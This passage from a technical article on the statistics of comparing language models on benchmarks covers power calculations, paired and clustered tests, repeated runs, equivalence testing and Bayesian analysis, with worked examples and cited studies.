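| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,620 |
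| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,890 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 | 23,500 |

Detecting a true difference of 3.8 points between systems that disagree as often as A and B takes about 1,020 questions, nearly eight times as many as the test has.

Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on a worked example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. The example assumes that a system's score on each question is the probability it assigns to the correct option, which removes the randomness of individual answers. If each system instead gave one randomly generated answer per question, the same assumptions would require about 3,900 questions. Averaging several runs would reduce that number. Miller describes the inputs as fictional but reasonable, and 1,000 is better read as a rough minimum than as a guarantee that a benchmark can detect a 3-point gap.

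Kotawala measured how many questions pairing saves on real data by comparing every pair of five open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons in total. A calculation for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and closely followed 1/(1 − r), so the saving was largest for the pairs whose answers were most alike. Kotawala attributes the independent-samples formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula subtracts the covariance between the two systems, so it already includes this saving.

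Kotawala tested the paired formula on three of the 40 pairs, with differences of 6.3 to 10.1 points, by calculating the required number of questions and drawing 1,000 random samples of that size from the real answers. The McNemar test reached significance in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

It is also easy to count the benefit of pairing twice. Many calculators handle only independent samples, so an analyst whose systems answered the same questions might multiply the calculator's result by 1 − r. This works if the result includes the variance of both systems, but if it includes only one, the adjusted number is half what it should be.

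In Kotawala's example, two systems have accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, and detecting the difference with 80% power requires 1,028 questions. A formula that includes both systems' variances gives 1,471 questions, or 1,030 after adjusting for the correlation. A formula that includes only one variance gives 736, or 515 after the same adjustment. A test with 515 questions would have about 51% power instead of the intended 80%.

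Kotawala reports that three of five common tools and formulas lead to this error, including the two-sample function in R's pwr package. The claim about pwr seems wrong, because its two-sample function uses both variances and gives 1,471. Starting from a one-sample formula can still lead to the error, however. A simple check is that, at a correlation of zero, the adjusted number should equal the full number per system for two separate tests.

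Kotawala also proposes reporting a resolution ratio, which divides the number of questions in the test by the number needed to detect a true difference as large as the observed gap. For A and B it is 130/1,020, or 0.13. For Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, it is about one half, even though the asymptotic test gave p = 0.049. Any gap that only just reaches significance has a ratio of about one half, because 1.96² is about half of 2.80². As Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio for a single pair contains the same information as the p-value. Unlike the p-value, though, it shows a benchmark's designers roughly how much larger the test would have to be.

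### Published gains compared with detectable ones

Card and colleagues drew language researchers' attention to this problem in 2020. They described a way to estimate the power of any statistical test. The method assumes a true difference and an agreement rate, simulates thousands of sets of results, and counts how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. They applied it to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that researchers then widely used to compare models.

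"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" (Card et al., 2020) estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing system that each GLUE test set could reliably detect. For WNLI, the smallest set with 147 questions, it was 5.26 points, while the surveyed papers claimed an average improvement of 1.72 points. The best system already scored 94.5%, so a new system would have had to correctly answer almost all of the roughly eight remaining questions for the gain to be detectable. Two larger GLUE test sets, each with more than 1,700 questions, also had average claimed gains below the detectable difference. The paper predicted that only 46% of the claimed improvements it examined came from comparisons with adequate statistical power.

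Six years later, Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, found a similar mismatch in research on answering questions about long videos. A model can't process every frame of a 44-minute video, so researchers developed many methods for choosing a few useful ones. Lin compared several of these methods with evenly spaced frames, keeping the model, the number of frames and the questions the same.

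When two sets of answers to 200 multiple-choice questions were compared, one set was right and the other wrong on 17.5% to 27.5% of the questions, so the smallest detectable difference was between 8.3 and 10.4 points. Most of the gains that earlier papers attributed to better frame selection were between 1 and 5 points. With all 900 questions in the benchmark, the smallest detectable difference fell to just over 4 points, and none of the selection methods was significantly better than using evenly spaced frames.

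Some of those earlier papers used more than 200 questions, so the mismatch is somewhat less severe than it first appears. Gains of 0.9 to 2.3 points were measured on 2,700 questions. At Lin's discordance rates, the smallest difference a test of that size can detect is about 2.3 to 2.8 points. A gain of 5.0 points was measured on 500 questions, where the smallest detectable difference is about 5.2 to 6.6 points. The largest gains were therefore close to the smallest difference their tests could detect, while the smaller gains were well below it.

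Lin also showed how widely a measured difference can vary when the test is too small to detect it. On all 900 questions, one selection method beat even spacing by 1.2 points. Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the same results, and in 95% of them the method's lead was between −4.0 and +6.5 points. The method trailed or tied with even spacing in more than a third of the subsets, and the difference was significant in only 2.8%. The original 200-question subset had shown a lead of 3.5 points, which was not unusual for a subset of that size, even though it was nearly three times the lead on the full set.

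The formula fails in one of the audit's comparisons, where only five of 200 questions (2.5%) were discordant. It gave a minimum detectable difference of 3.1 points, but the exact test that Lin used can't reach significance with only five discordant questions.

*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) compared four models with their 4-bit quantized versions, which are compressed by storing the model's numbers less precisely. On 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, the scores changed by 0.4 to 3.2 points. At a discordance rate of 10%, the minimum detectable difference was 4.0 points, larger than every observed change. At 5%, it was 2.8 points, and the largest change exceeded it.

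They couldn't tell which applied because they hadn't kept the answers to individual questions. Singh's measurements suggest that the higher value was more realistic in that case. The largest change was on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where Singh found a median discordance rate of 9.2% under compression. At that rate, the detectable difference would be 3.8 points.

To avoid the problem, Zhuang and colleagues recommend that researchers record five things before a test: the set of questions the claim is about, the significance level and power, the highest discordance rate they expect, the resulting minimum detectable difference, and a commitment to keep the individual answers. After the test, the researchers calculate a Wilson interval for the discordance rate. If its upper end is above the highest rate they expected, they recalculate the minimum detectable difference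 using the upper end.

A and B had 25 discordant questions out of 130, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 27% for the discordance rate. If the analyst had assumed a rate of 20% before the test and the true rate was 27%, the minimum detectable difference would be 12.7 points instead of 11.0.

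## Repeated runs and related questions

The minimum detectable difference of 10.8 points for A and B assumes a single run of each system on 130 unrelated questions. Running each system several times lowers that figure. If many questions share a source, the real figure is usually higher.

### What a single run hides

Two runs of the same system can differ on whether they get a question right. If A has probability x of answering a question correctly, two runs of A will differ on it with probability 2x(1 − x). So some of the 25 discordant questions between A and B may be ones where the systems are equally good and one answered wrong by chance. One run of each system isn't enough to distinguish these from questions that A reliably gets right and B reliably misses. The exact McNemar test is still valid, because its p-value of 0.42 allows for chance in both the choice of questions and the runs,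 but the variation between runs makes real differences harder to detect.

A model's total score can be stable across runs even when its individual answers aren't. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of whether language models can operate particle physics software, ran ten models five times each on 28 tasks. The standard deviation of a model's score between runs averaged 1.3 points, yet the result changed between pass and fail at least once in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task.

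Other tests are much less stable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one system 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which tests the use of software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task were an independent coin toss weighted to the average score of 69.4%, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, so the runs varied about as much as independent answers could. Some of the variation came from the marking, because a language model judged the results and wrote new marking criteria each time.

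Hardware can also change a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). In theory this gives the same answer every time. They ran each model in 12 settings that differed only in the type and number of graphics processors and the number of questions processed together. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, run in the 16-bit BF16 format, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the settings.

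The cause is rounding. In BF16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 and 1 and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1. Different hardware settings add numbers in different orders, and the tiny discrepancy can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. A reasoning model then generates thousands more tokens that depend on that choice. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of this model's responses diverged at some point between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

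The often-quoted 9-point figure is for AIME, an exam with only 30 problems, so it amounts to fewer than three problems. The share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin has almost the same standard deviation. On MATH500 the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, and in FP32 the variation on AIME disappeared. Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 for reporting a single greedy run, and otherwise averaging several runs with random sampling.

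### Averaging several answers per question

Suppose each system answers every question K times, and its score on a question is the average of those answers. Miller extends the power formula to this case:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √( (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n )

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between repeated answers to the same question, written E[x(1 − x)] earlier. The other term, ω², measures how much A's advantage over B varies from question to question:

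ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

Only the σ² terms shrink as K grows. Repeated runs measure more precisely how A and B do on these 130 questions, but not how they would do on questions the test left out. If A's lead comes from a few topics that the test covers unusually well, the lead will remain after a thousand runs. Reducing ω²/n requires more questions.

In Miller's example, each system's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which gives σ² = 1/6 and Var(x) = 1/12. The two systems' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Miller sets ω² at 1/9, but this looks like an arithmetic slip, since these conditions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. The table shows the minimum detectable difference on 130 questions for both values of ω².

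| Answers per question (K) | ω² = 1/9, as published | ω² = 1/12, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 points | 15.9 points |
| 2 | 13.0 points | 12.3 points |
| 4 | 10.8 points | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 9.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Unlimited | 8.2 points | 7.1 points |

The slip makes little difference here, but it also affects Miller's example of detecting a 3-point gap, which should require about 730 questions instead of 969.

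Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. These assumptions are pessimistic for A and B because they imply that the systems would disagree on more than 40% of questions in a single run, instead of 19%. If half the variance in the gap between A and B came from answers changing between runs, five runs each would lower the minimum detectable difference from 10.8 points to 8.3, and no number of runs could bring it below 7.6.

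How much repeated runs help depends on whether the aim is to measure one system or to compare two. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems, so there was little variation to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval for a single score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

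Wang is much more optimistic about comparing models. For two typical models that get about half of HumanEval's 164 questions right, Wang estimates that averaging repeated runs lowers the gap needed for significance from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

These findings are compatible because comparing two models on the same questions cancels the differences in difficulty they share, but not the randomness in their answers. If two models were like the median one in Zhou and colleagues' data and their chances of success had a correlation of 0.5 across problems, unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error of the gap by 23%. With a correlation of 0.9, repeats would reduce it by 52%. Repeats are therefore most useful for comparing closely related models, such as two versions of the same model.

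Repeated runs also cost money. Zhou and colleagues calculate that on their benchmark, five runs per problem make the best use of a budget when a new problem costs about 73 times as much as one answer. If problems are cheaper than that, more of the budget should go to writing them. Their programs ran at a low level of randomness, and greater randomness would make repeats more valuable.

### Pooled answers and lower temperatures

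Ten runs of a 130-question test give 1,300 marked answers per system, but treating them as answers to 1,300 separate questions can overstate the significance of a gap. Suppose A and B each give the same answers in every run. Counting all ten runs then turns the 15–10 split into 150–100, and the exact p-value falls from 0.42 to about 0.002, although the nine extra runs added no information.

Zhou and colleagues found on real data that pooling five runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation counted lasting differences in difficulty as variation between runs. When they calculated intervals with each problem as one unit, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

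The remedy is to average each system's scores for its repeated answers to a question before comparing the systems, so that each question contributes one difference. Those differences are usually fractions, so they require the sign-flip test.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable option, so its answers hardly vary between runs. Miller's example is a true-or-false test on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. This raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which exactly offsets the lost variance between repeated answers to the same question. A single run is therefore as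 noisy as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces the noise.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. Testing at zero would then overstate its accuracy for someone who plans to use it at the normal temperature.

Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do. When models were compared, most of the variation came from differences between answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without writing out its reasoning, Miller suggests leaving the temperature alone and using the probability the model gives the correct option as the score, as in the 969-question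 example.

### Questions that share a source

Answers to ten questions about one passage are correlated, though less strongly than ten answers to one question. A system that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Answers are also correlated when questions are made from one template by changing the names and numbers, or when programming tasks are taken from one project.

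Suppose a test has groups of m questions each, and any two questions in the same group have a correlation of ρ between their scores. If a single question has variance v, the total for a group has variance mv for the separate questions plus m(m − 1)ρv for the pairs. Dividing by mv, the variance that m unrelated questions would have, gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative. With 13 groups of 10 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 130 questions are as informative as about 68 unrelated ones. The standard error is 38% larger than the usual formula gives. With 65 passages of two questions each, at the same correlation, the 130 questions would be as informative as about 118 unrelated ones.

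For real tests, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which don't require an estimate of ρ. The analyst subtracts the average score from each question's score and adds up the results within each group. Squaring the group totals, adding the squares and taking the square root gives the standard error after division by n:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ (group total)² )

If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the group totals are large, and so is the standard error. Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about passages, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the ratio.

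| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (November 2026), Qiu tested the effect of related questions by drawing sets of problems in different ways from GSM-Symbolic, in which each template produces many versions of a school mathematics problem. A small mathematics model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation between draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual 95% confidence interval was about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

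The correlation within a template was 0.74, so extra versions of the same template added very little. With 20 templates, going from five problems per template to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. Tasks from the same software project are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 projects, the typical correlation within a project was about 0.04. With that correlation, 130 tasks split equally among 13 projects would give about as much precision as 96 unrelated tasks.

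Qiu's figures are for one system's score. A comparison of two systems depends on the correlation between the per-question differences, that is, on whether A's advantage over B is concentrated in certain groups of questions.

Kotawala compared the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were unresolved, meaning the test had too few questions to detect a true difference of that size with 80% power. Treating the questions in each subject as a group raised the number of unresolved gaps to six.

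The median correlation was only 0.001, but each group had about 859 questions, so even small correlations could matter a great deal. Between the fourth and fifth models, a correlation of 0.036 gave a design effect of 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. In groups of ten questions, the same correlation would give a design effect of 1.3.

The result depends on how the analyst groups the questions. Splitting each subject in half left five gaps unresolved, and grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty left all nine unresolved. The second result is hard to interpret because nobody builds a test by picking difficulty levels at random. Grouping by subject is also questionable. If the claim is about these 14 subjects in these proportions, another version of the test would cover the same subjects, so differences between them would not add chance variation.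 Treating subjects as groups makes sense only if the 14 are a sample from a wider range of subjects that the claim is meant to cover.

Qiu showed the difference on MATH500 by sorting the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The usual 95% intervals were right 58% of the time when each draw took all the problems from 12 random combinations, and 99% of the time when every draw kept the same mix of subjects and difficulty. An analyst should therefore group questions by whatever would change in a new version of the test, such as the passages or templates.

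### Tests for grouped questions

The exact McNemar test treats each discordant question as an independent coin toss. If several of these questions come from one passage and all favour the same system, they are closer to a single toss, and the p-value will be too small.

Suppose the 130 questions come from 13 passages with ten questions each, and A wins the discordant questions 18–7. The exact p-value is 0.043, which is significant. But eight of the 11 questions in A's lead come from one passage, which B may have misread. On the other passages, A leads by two questions on each of two, leads by one on each of three, trails by one on each of four, and ties on three.

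The usual replacement is to flip the signs of whole groups. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general version for economic data. For two systems and groups of equal size, it is the sign-flip test applied to each group's total difference instead of the difference on each question. With 13 groups, there are 8,192 combinations of signs. For the 18–7 example, the p-value is 0.31, so the evidence that A is better is weak.

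A quicker alternative is Durkalski and colleagues' adjusted McNemar test, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used to compare patients' answers with their relatives'. Each patient-relative pair answered several questions, so the answers weren't independent. For groups of equal size, the test divides the total lead by the square root of the sum of the squared group leads. In the example this is 11/√79 = 1.24, which gives p = 0.22. The test relies on a normal approximation, though, and 13 groups are few for that.

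Clustered standard errors have the same weakness. Cai and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that common methods of this kind become unreliable with fewer than about 40 groups. A test that flips signs by group works with far fewer. But it needs at least six groups to reach significance at the 0.05 level, however many questions each group contains, just as the exact McNemar test needs six discordant questions. The groups must also be independent of one another, and *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) adds that none can be negligibly small. The theory behind the test assumes many observations in each group, so with ten questions per passage its error rate is only approximately 5%.

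Hierarchical Bayesian models are another option. Bowyer and colleagues' version for a single system gives each passage its own accuracy, which varies around the system's overall accuracy. The model estimates the overall accuracy and the amount of variation together. In simulations with up to 100 questions, the normal formula's intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely, even with clustered standard errors. Of the methods tested, only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every size.

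That comparison favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated data followed the same model that the method assumed. In further tests with different spreads of true accuracy, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the normal formula. It can also account for repeated runs and groups of related questions at the same time. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a model with answers nested within questions and questions nested within larger groups. Each question's estimate draws on data from the other questions in its group, which makes the estimates more stable for questions with few answers.

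No method can reliably estimate variation between groups from a test that has only a few groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. With 40 programming tasks from two projects, they contained it 53% of the time, and with 40 tasks from one project, they never did. Widening the usual interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other systems' earlier results raised this to about 95% for both sets of programming tasks. But the correlation within projects varied considerably between systems, so an estimate from earlier systems may be wrong for a new one.

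## What significant and non-significant results show

With right-or-wrong scoring, no test finds the gap between A and B significant. That doesn't mean the two systems are equally good. A confidence interval for the true difference shows how much the 130 questions leave open. If g is the observed gap and d is the discordance rate, the 95% interval is

g ± 1.96 × √( (d − g²)/n )

For A and B, the gap and its standard error are both about 3.8 points, so the interval runs from −3.7 to +11.4 points. The true difference could be anything from a lead of nearly 4 points for B to a lead of 11 points for A. Zero is inside the interval, but a true lead of 5 or even 7 points for A fits the answers better than no difference.

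### Power calculated after the test

After a non-significant result, people often ask how much power the test had, and they usually calculate it by treating the observed gap as the true difference. For A and B, this gives a power of about 17%, which seems to explain why the test found no significant difference.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this "observed power" adds nothing to the p-value. Both are calculated from the gap divided by its standard error, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power. In a two-sided z-test, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to 50%, 0.10 to 38%, and 0.32 (the asymptotic p-value for A and B) to 17%. Observed power is always low when the result isn't significant, so it can't support the argument some analysts hope to make, that there is probably nothing to find because a test with high power found nothing. Hoenig and Heisey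 found articles in 19 scientific journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment.

The true difference can be larger than the minimum detectable difference even when a result is not significant. For A and B, the minimum detectable difference is 10.8 points, so a true lead of 11 points would have had a better than 80% chance of producing a significant result. The data still don't rule out an 11-point lead, because it is inside the 95% interval.

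This reasoning can also rank the evidence in the wrong order. Suppose A leads by five questions in two comparisons, with a 10–5 split in one and a 37–32 split in the other. The minimum detectable differences are 8.3 and 17.9 points, so the first comparison looks like better evidence that the systems are equal. Yet its p-value is lower, 0.30 against 0.63, which means its result is less compatible with equality. The confidence intervals are −2.0 to +9.6 points for the first comparison and −8.7 to +16.4 for the second. The first interval excludes more of the large differences, but a larger share of it favours A.

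Some power calculations are still useful after the data are in. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) repeats earlier warnings against applying the criticism of observed power to all such calculations. If the assumed difference comes from outside the results, such as the smallest gain worth paying for, the calculation shows how likely the test was to detect a difference of that size. Kotawala's resolution ratio starts from the observed gap, but as a guide to benchmark size, and Kotawala warns that a low ratio does not show that two systems are equal.

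### Showing that two systems are nearly equal

To show that two systems are equivalent, the analyst must first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the systems differ by at least that margin, the reverse of the usual assumption of no difference. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether A could be ahead by the margin or more and one of whether B could be. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the systems count as equivalent within the margin.

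The systems pass the equivalence test if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely inside the margin, a shortcut that Hoenig and Heisey credit to the statistician Donald Schuirmann. The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in one tail. For A and B, it runs from −2.5 to +10.1 points, so they would fail even with a margin of 10 points.

Equivalence within a narrow margin takes a lot of questions. If the true difference is zero, the number needed for 80% power is

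n ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² × d/m² = 8.56 × d/m²

where m is the margin. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 used for detecting a difference, because bad luck in either direction can now spoil the result. The 20% risk of failure splits into 10% on each side.

| Margin | Questions at 10% discordance | Questions at 20% discordance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 86 | 170 |
| 8 points | 134 | 270 |
| 5 points | 340 | 690 |
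| 3 points | 950 | 1,900 |
| 2 points | 2,140 | 4,280 |

A set of 130 questions can show equivalence only within about 8 points, even for systems that disagree on just 10% of questions. The number of questions needed rises steeply if the true difference isn't zero. With a margin of 2 points, a true difference of 1 point and disagreement on 10% of questions, the test needs about 6,200 questions.

Singh published similar tables for compressed language models but used 0.84 in the formula. So if the true difference is zero, a test of the listed size would show equivalence only about 60% of the time, instead of the stated 80%. For MMLU with a 2-point margin, Singh lists 2,164 questions, but reaching 80% would take about 3,000.

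In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 77 questions from an official law school admission test and 1,037 questions from ten earlier tests. Ku checked whether prompt wording or option order affected accuracy, using a margin of 2 points. Ku ran equivalence tests only on the larger set because the smaller one could not show equivalence within that margin. With 77 questions, a single question answered correctly under only one of the two conditions being compared creates a gap of 1.3 points and extends the 90% interval to 3.4 points.

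A high p-value alone doesn't show that two scores are equivalent. In the large set, shuffling the options changed whether GPT-5 was right on only five questions, three in one direction and two in the other. It changed whether a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, was right on 259 questions, 130 in one direction and 129 in the other. Both p-values are 1.000, but only GPT-5 passed the equivalence test. With so many changes, the small model's 90% interval extends about 2.5 points either side of zero, which is too wide to pass.

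Claims of equivalence seldom meet this standard. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None had declared a margin in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible". The claims may still be true, and by Singh's formula only one of the 11 that Singh could assess rested on too few questions for a 2-point margin. But about 71% of the 1,707 model-task pairings in Singh's wider collection were neither significantly different nor equivalent within 2 points. Most of these comparisons used too few questions to establish either result.

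The choice of margin can decide whether two scores count as equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, compared six conditions with 530 dialogues in each. Three of the 15 pairs were equivalent within 5 points, and all 15 were within 10. An analyst who picks the margin after seeing the intervals can always declare equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from its data but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be. Similarly, the 130 questions are evidence that A does not lead B by more than about 10 points. This is a much weaker claim than saying they are interchangeable.

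Two scores can also differ significantly and still count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) tested 12 models on 900 matched puzzles in English and Korean. Four models did significantly better in one language, by at most 4.8 points, yet all 12 were equivalent across languages within the study's margin of 10 points. That margin is generous, since 4.8 points would be a large gap between neighbours on many leaderboards.

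Ku may be too quick to dismiss a gain of about 1.7 points as too small to matter in practice. Taking the majority answer from five runs raised GPT-5's score on the 1,037 questions from 97.3% to 99.0%. This corrected 18 answers, nearly two thirds of GPT-5's errors, and introduced no new ones. The 90% interval for the gain runs from about 1.1 to 2.4 points, so it fails the study's own 2-point test of equivalence.

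### Why significant gaps are often too large

On a small test, a significant gap usually overstates the true difference. Suppose A's true score is 3 points higher than B's, and they disagree on 15% of questions. On 130 questions the standard error is 3.4 points, so the power is about 14%. To be significant, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 × 3.4, or 6.7 points, which is more than twice the true difference. The gaps that pass this threshold average about 8.4 points, nearly three times the true difference.

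Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this multiple the exaggeration ratio and call a significant result in the wrong direction a sign error. The table gives both for 130 questions and 15% discordance, using the normal approximation.

| True difference | Power | Average significant gap | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 8.0 points | 8.0 | 20% |
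| 2 points | 9% | 8.2 points | 4.1 | 6% |
| 3 points | 14% | 8.4 points | 2.8 | 1.6% |
| 5 points | 31% | 8.9 points | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 9.5 points | 80% | 10.7 points | 1.1 | almost none |

The average significant gap is between 8 and 9 points whether the true difference is 1 point or 5. So the size of a significant 8-point lead on a test this small is very weak evidence of how much better the system is. According to Gelman and Carlin, serious exaggeration starts when power is below 50%, and sign errors start when it is below 10%.

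Their main example has almost the same standard error, 3.3 percentage points. A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on the sex ratio at birth suggested a true difference well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, about one significant result in five would be in the wrong direction, and the average significant estimate would be eight times the true difference.

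The calculation requires an estimate of the true difference from another source, because the observed gap may be inflated. For a compressed model and its original, Singh's median change of two to three points is a reasonable starting point. For two unrelated models, the analyst could use their gap on a much larger benchmark of similar questions.

Ku's study seems to contain a misleading significant result. On the 77 official questions, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2% with a minimal prompt and 70.1% when told to reply with only a letter. Scores differed significantly across the study's three prompts (p = 0.010). On the 1,037 questions, the model scored half a point lower with the letter-only prompt than with the minimal one, and the three prompts did not differ significantly (p = 0.62). Ku tested eight models, so one misleading p-value is not surprising. Choosing the top system on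 a leaderboard inflates its score in a similar way, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the winner's curse.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures don't help with designing studies or interpreting results. It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. For A and B, the test could require the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 2 points. With 25 discordant questions, A would then need a lead of 13 questions instead of 11.

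Unlike the exaggeration ratio, a minimum-effect test does not require a guess about the true difference. The ratio is also easy to misuse. It is an average over many significant results, so dividing one gap by it does not give a corrected estimate. But it is a good warning against quoting a significant gap from a small test as the size of an improvement. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, recommends the measures to others but would not typically use them himself, because he prefers not to summarise data by statistical significance at all.

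### The probability that A is better

Someone choosing between A and B probably wants to know the probability that A is better. A Bayesian analysis gives that probability, but a p-value doesn't. Bowyer and colleagues consider this one of the main benefits of Bayesian analysis, and they recommend a paired version when the answers to individual questions are available.

The simplest paired analysis uses only the discordant questions. Let θ be the share of discordant questions in the whole population that A would answer correctly, so A is better if θ is above one half. With a uniform prior for θ, the 15–10 split gives the posterior distribution Beta(16, 11). The probability that A is better is then 84%, compared with 76% from the two totals alone.

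This 84% leaves a probability of 0.16 that B is better, which is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value of 0.33. The match holds for any split, because the uniform prior has the same effect as giving the observed split half weight. Removing one of A's 15 wins from the Bayesian calculation raises the probability that B is better to 0.21, the one-sided exact p-value. As with the two totals, the probability adds no information to the p-value, although "84% likely to be better" sounds far more encouraging than "p = 0.33".

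The 84% also includes every lead for A, however small. Under roughly the same assumptions, there is a 25% chance that the systems are within 2 points of each other and a 38% chance that A is more than 5 points ahead.

On 130 questions, the choice of prior matters a lot. Under a uniform prior for θ, a 15-point lead is as plausible as a 1-point lead, which is hard to believe of two similar models. The table shows the results with other priors. The last three priors are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the last column assumes the same gap and discordance rate on 1,020 questions.

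| Belief about the true difference before the test | A is better, 130 questions | Best estimate of A's lead, 130 questions | A is better, 1,020 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 84% | 3.8 points | over 99% |
| Probably close to zero | 73% | 1.5 points | 99% |
| A probably about 3 points ahead | 92% | 3.3 points | over 99% |
| B probably about 3 points ahead | 43% | −0.4 points | 98% |

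All four analysts would agree that A is almost certainly better if the test had 1,020 questions, but with 130, one of them would still think B is probably better. The prior centred on zero also shrinks A's estimated lead from 3.8 points to 1.5. If that prior is realistic, the shrinkage counteracts the exaggeration of large gaps.

A prior can come from earlier results. In simulations with 30 questions, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) used results from older versions of models as the prior for ranking new ones. This made the rankings more accurate when each question had only a few trials, but when the older results had too much weight, the rankings became worse than those from a uniform prior as trials accumulated. Analysts can report the probability under two or three priors so that readers can see how much of it comes from the test.

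If A and B cost the same and are otherwise equal, A is the better choice even if the gap is not significant. In the earlier case of a true 3-point difference and 15% discordance, always choosing the higher scorer picks the better system about 81% of the time, even though the gap is significant only 14% of the time. If B is cheaper, the likely size of the difference matters more. With the prior centred on zero, choosing B gives up about 1.5 points of accuracy on average, which a large saving could easily justify.

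A public claim that A is better needs a stricter rule. If a developer announced a winner whenever the uniform-prior probability passed 80%, about 40% of comparisons between equally good systems would produce an announcement. A significance test at the 0.05 level limits that to 5% or less. If A is already in use and B might replace it, the relevant number is the upper end of the interval, because B could still be 11 points worse.

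## Comparing many systems and reusing the same questions

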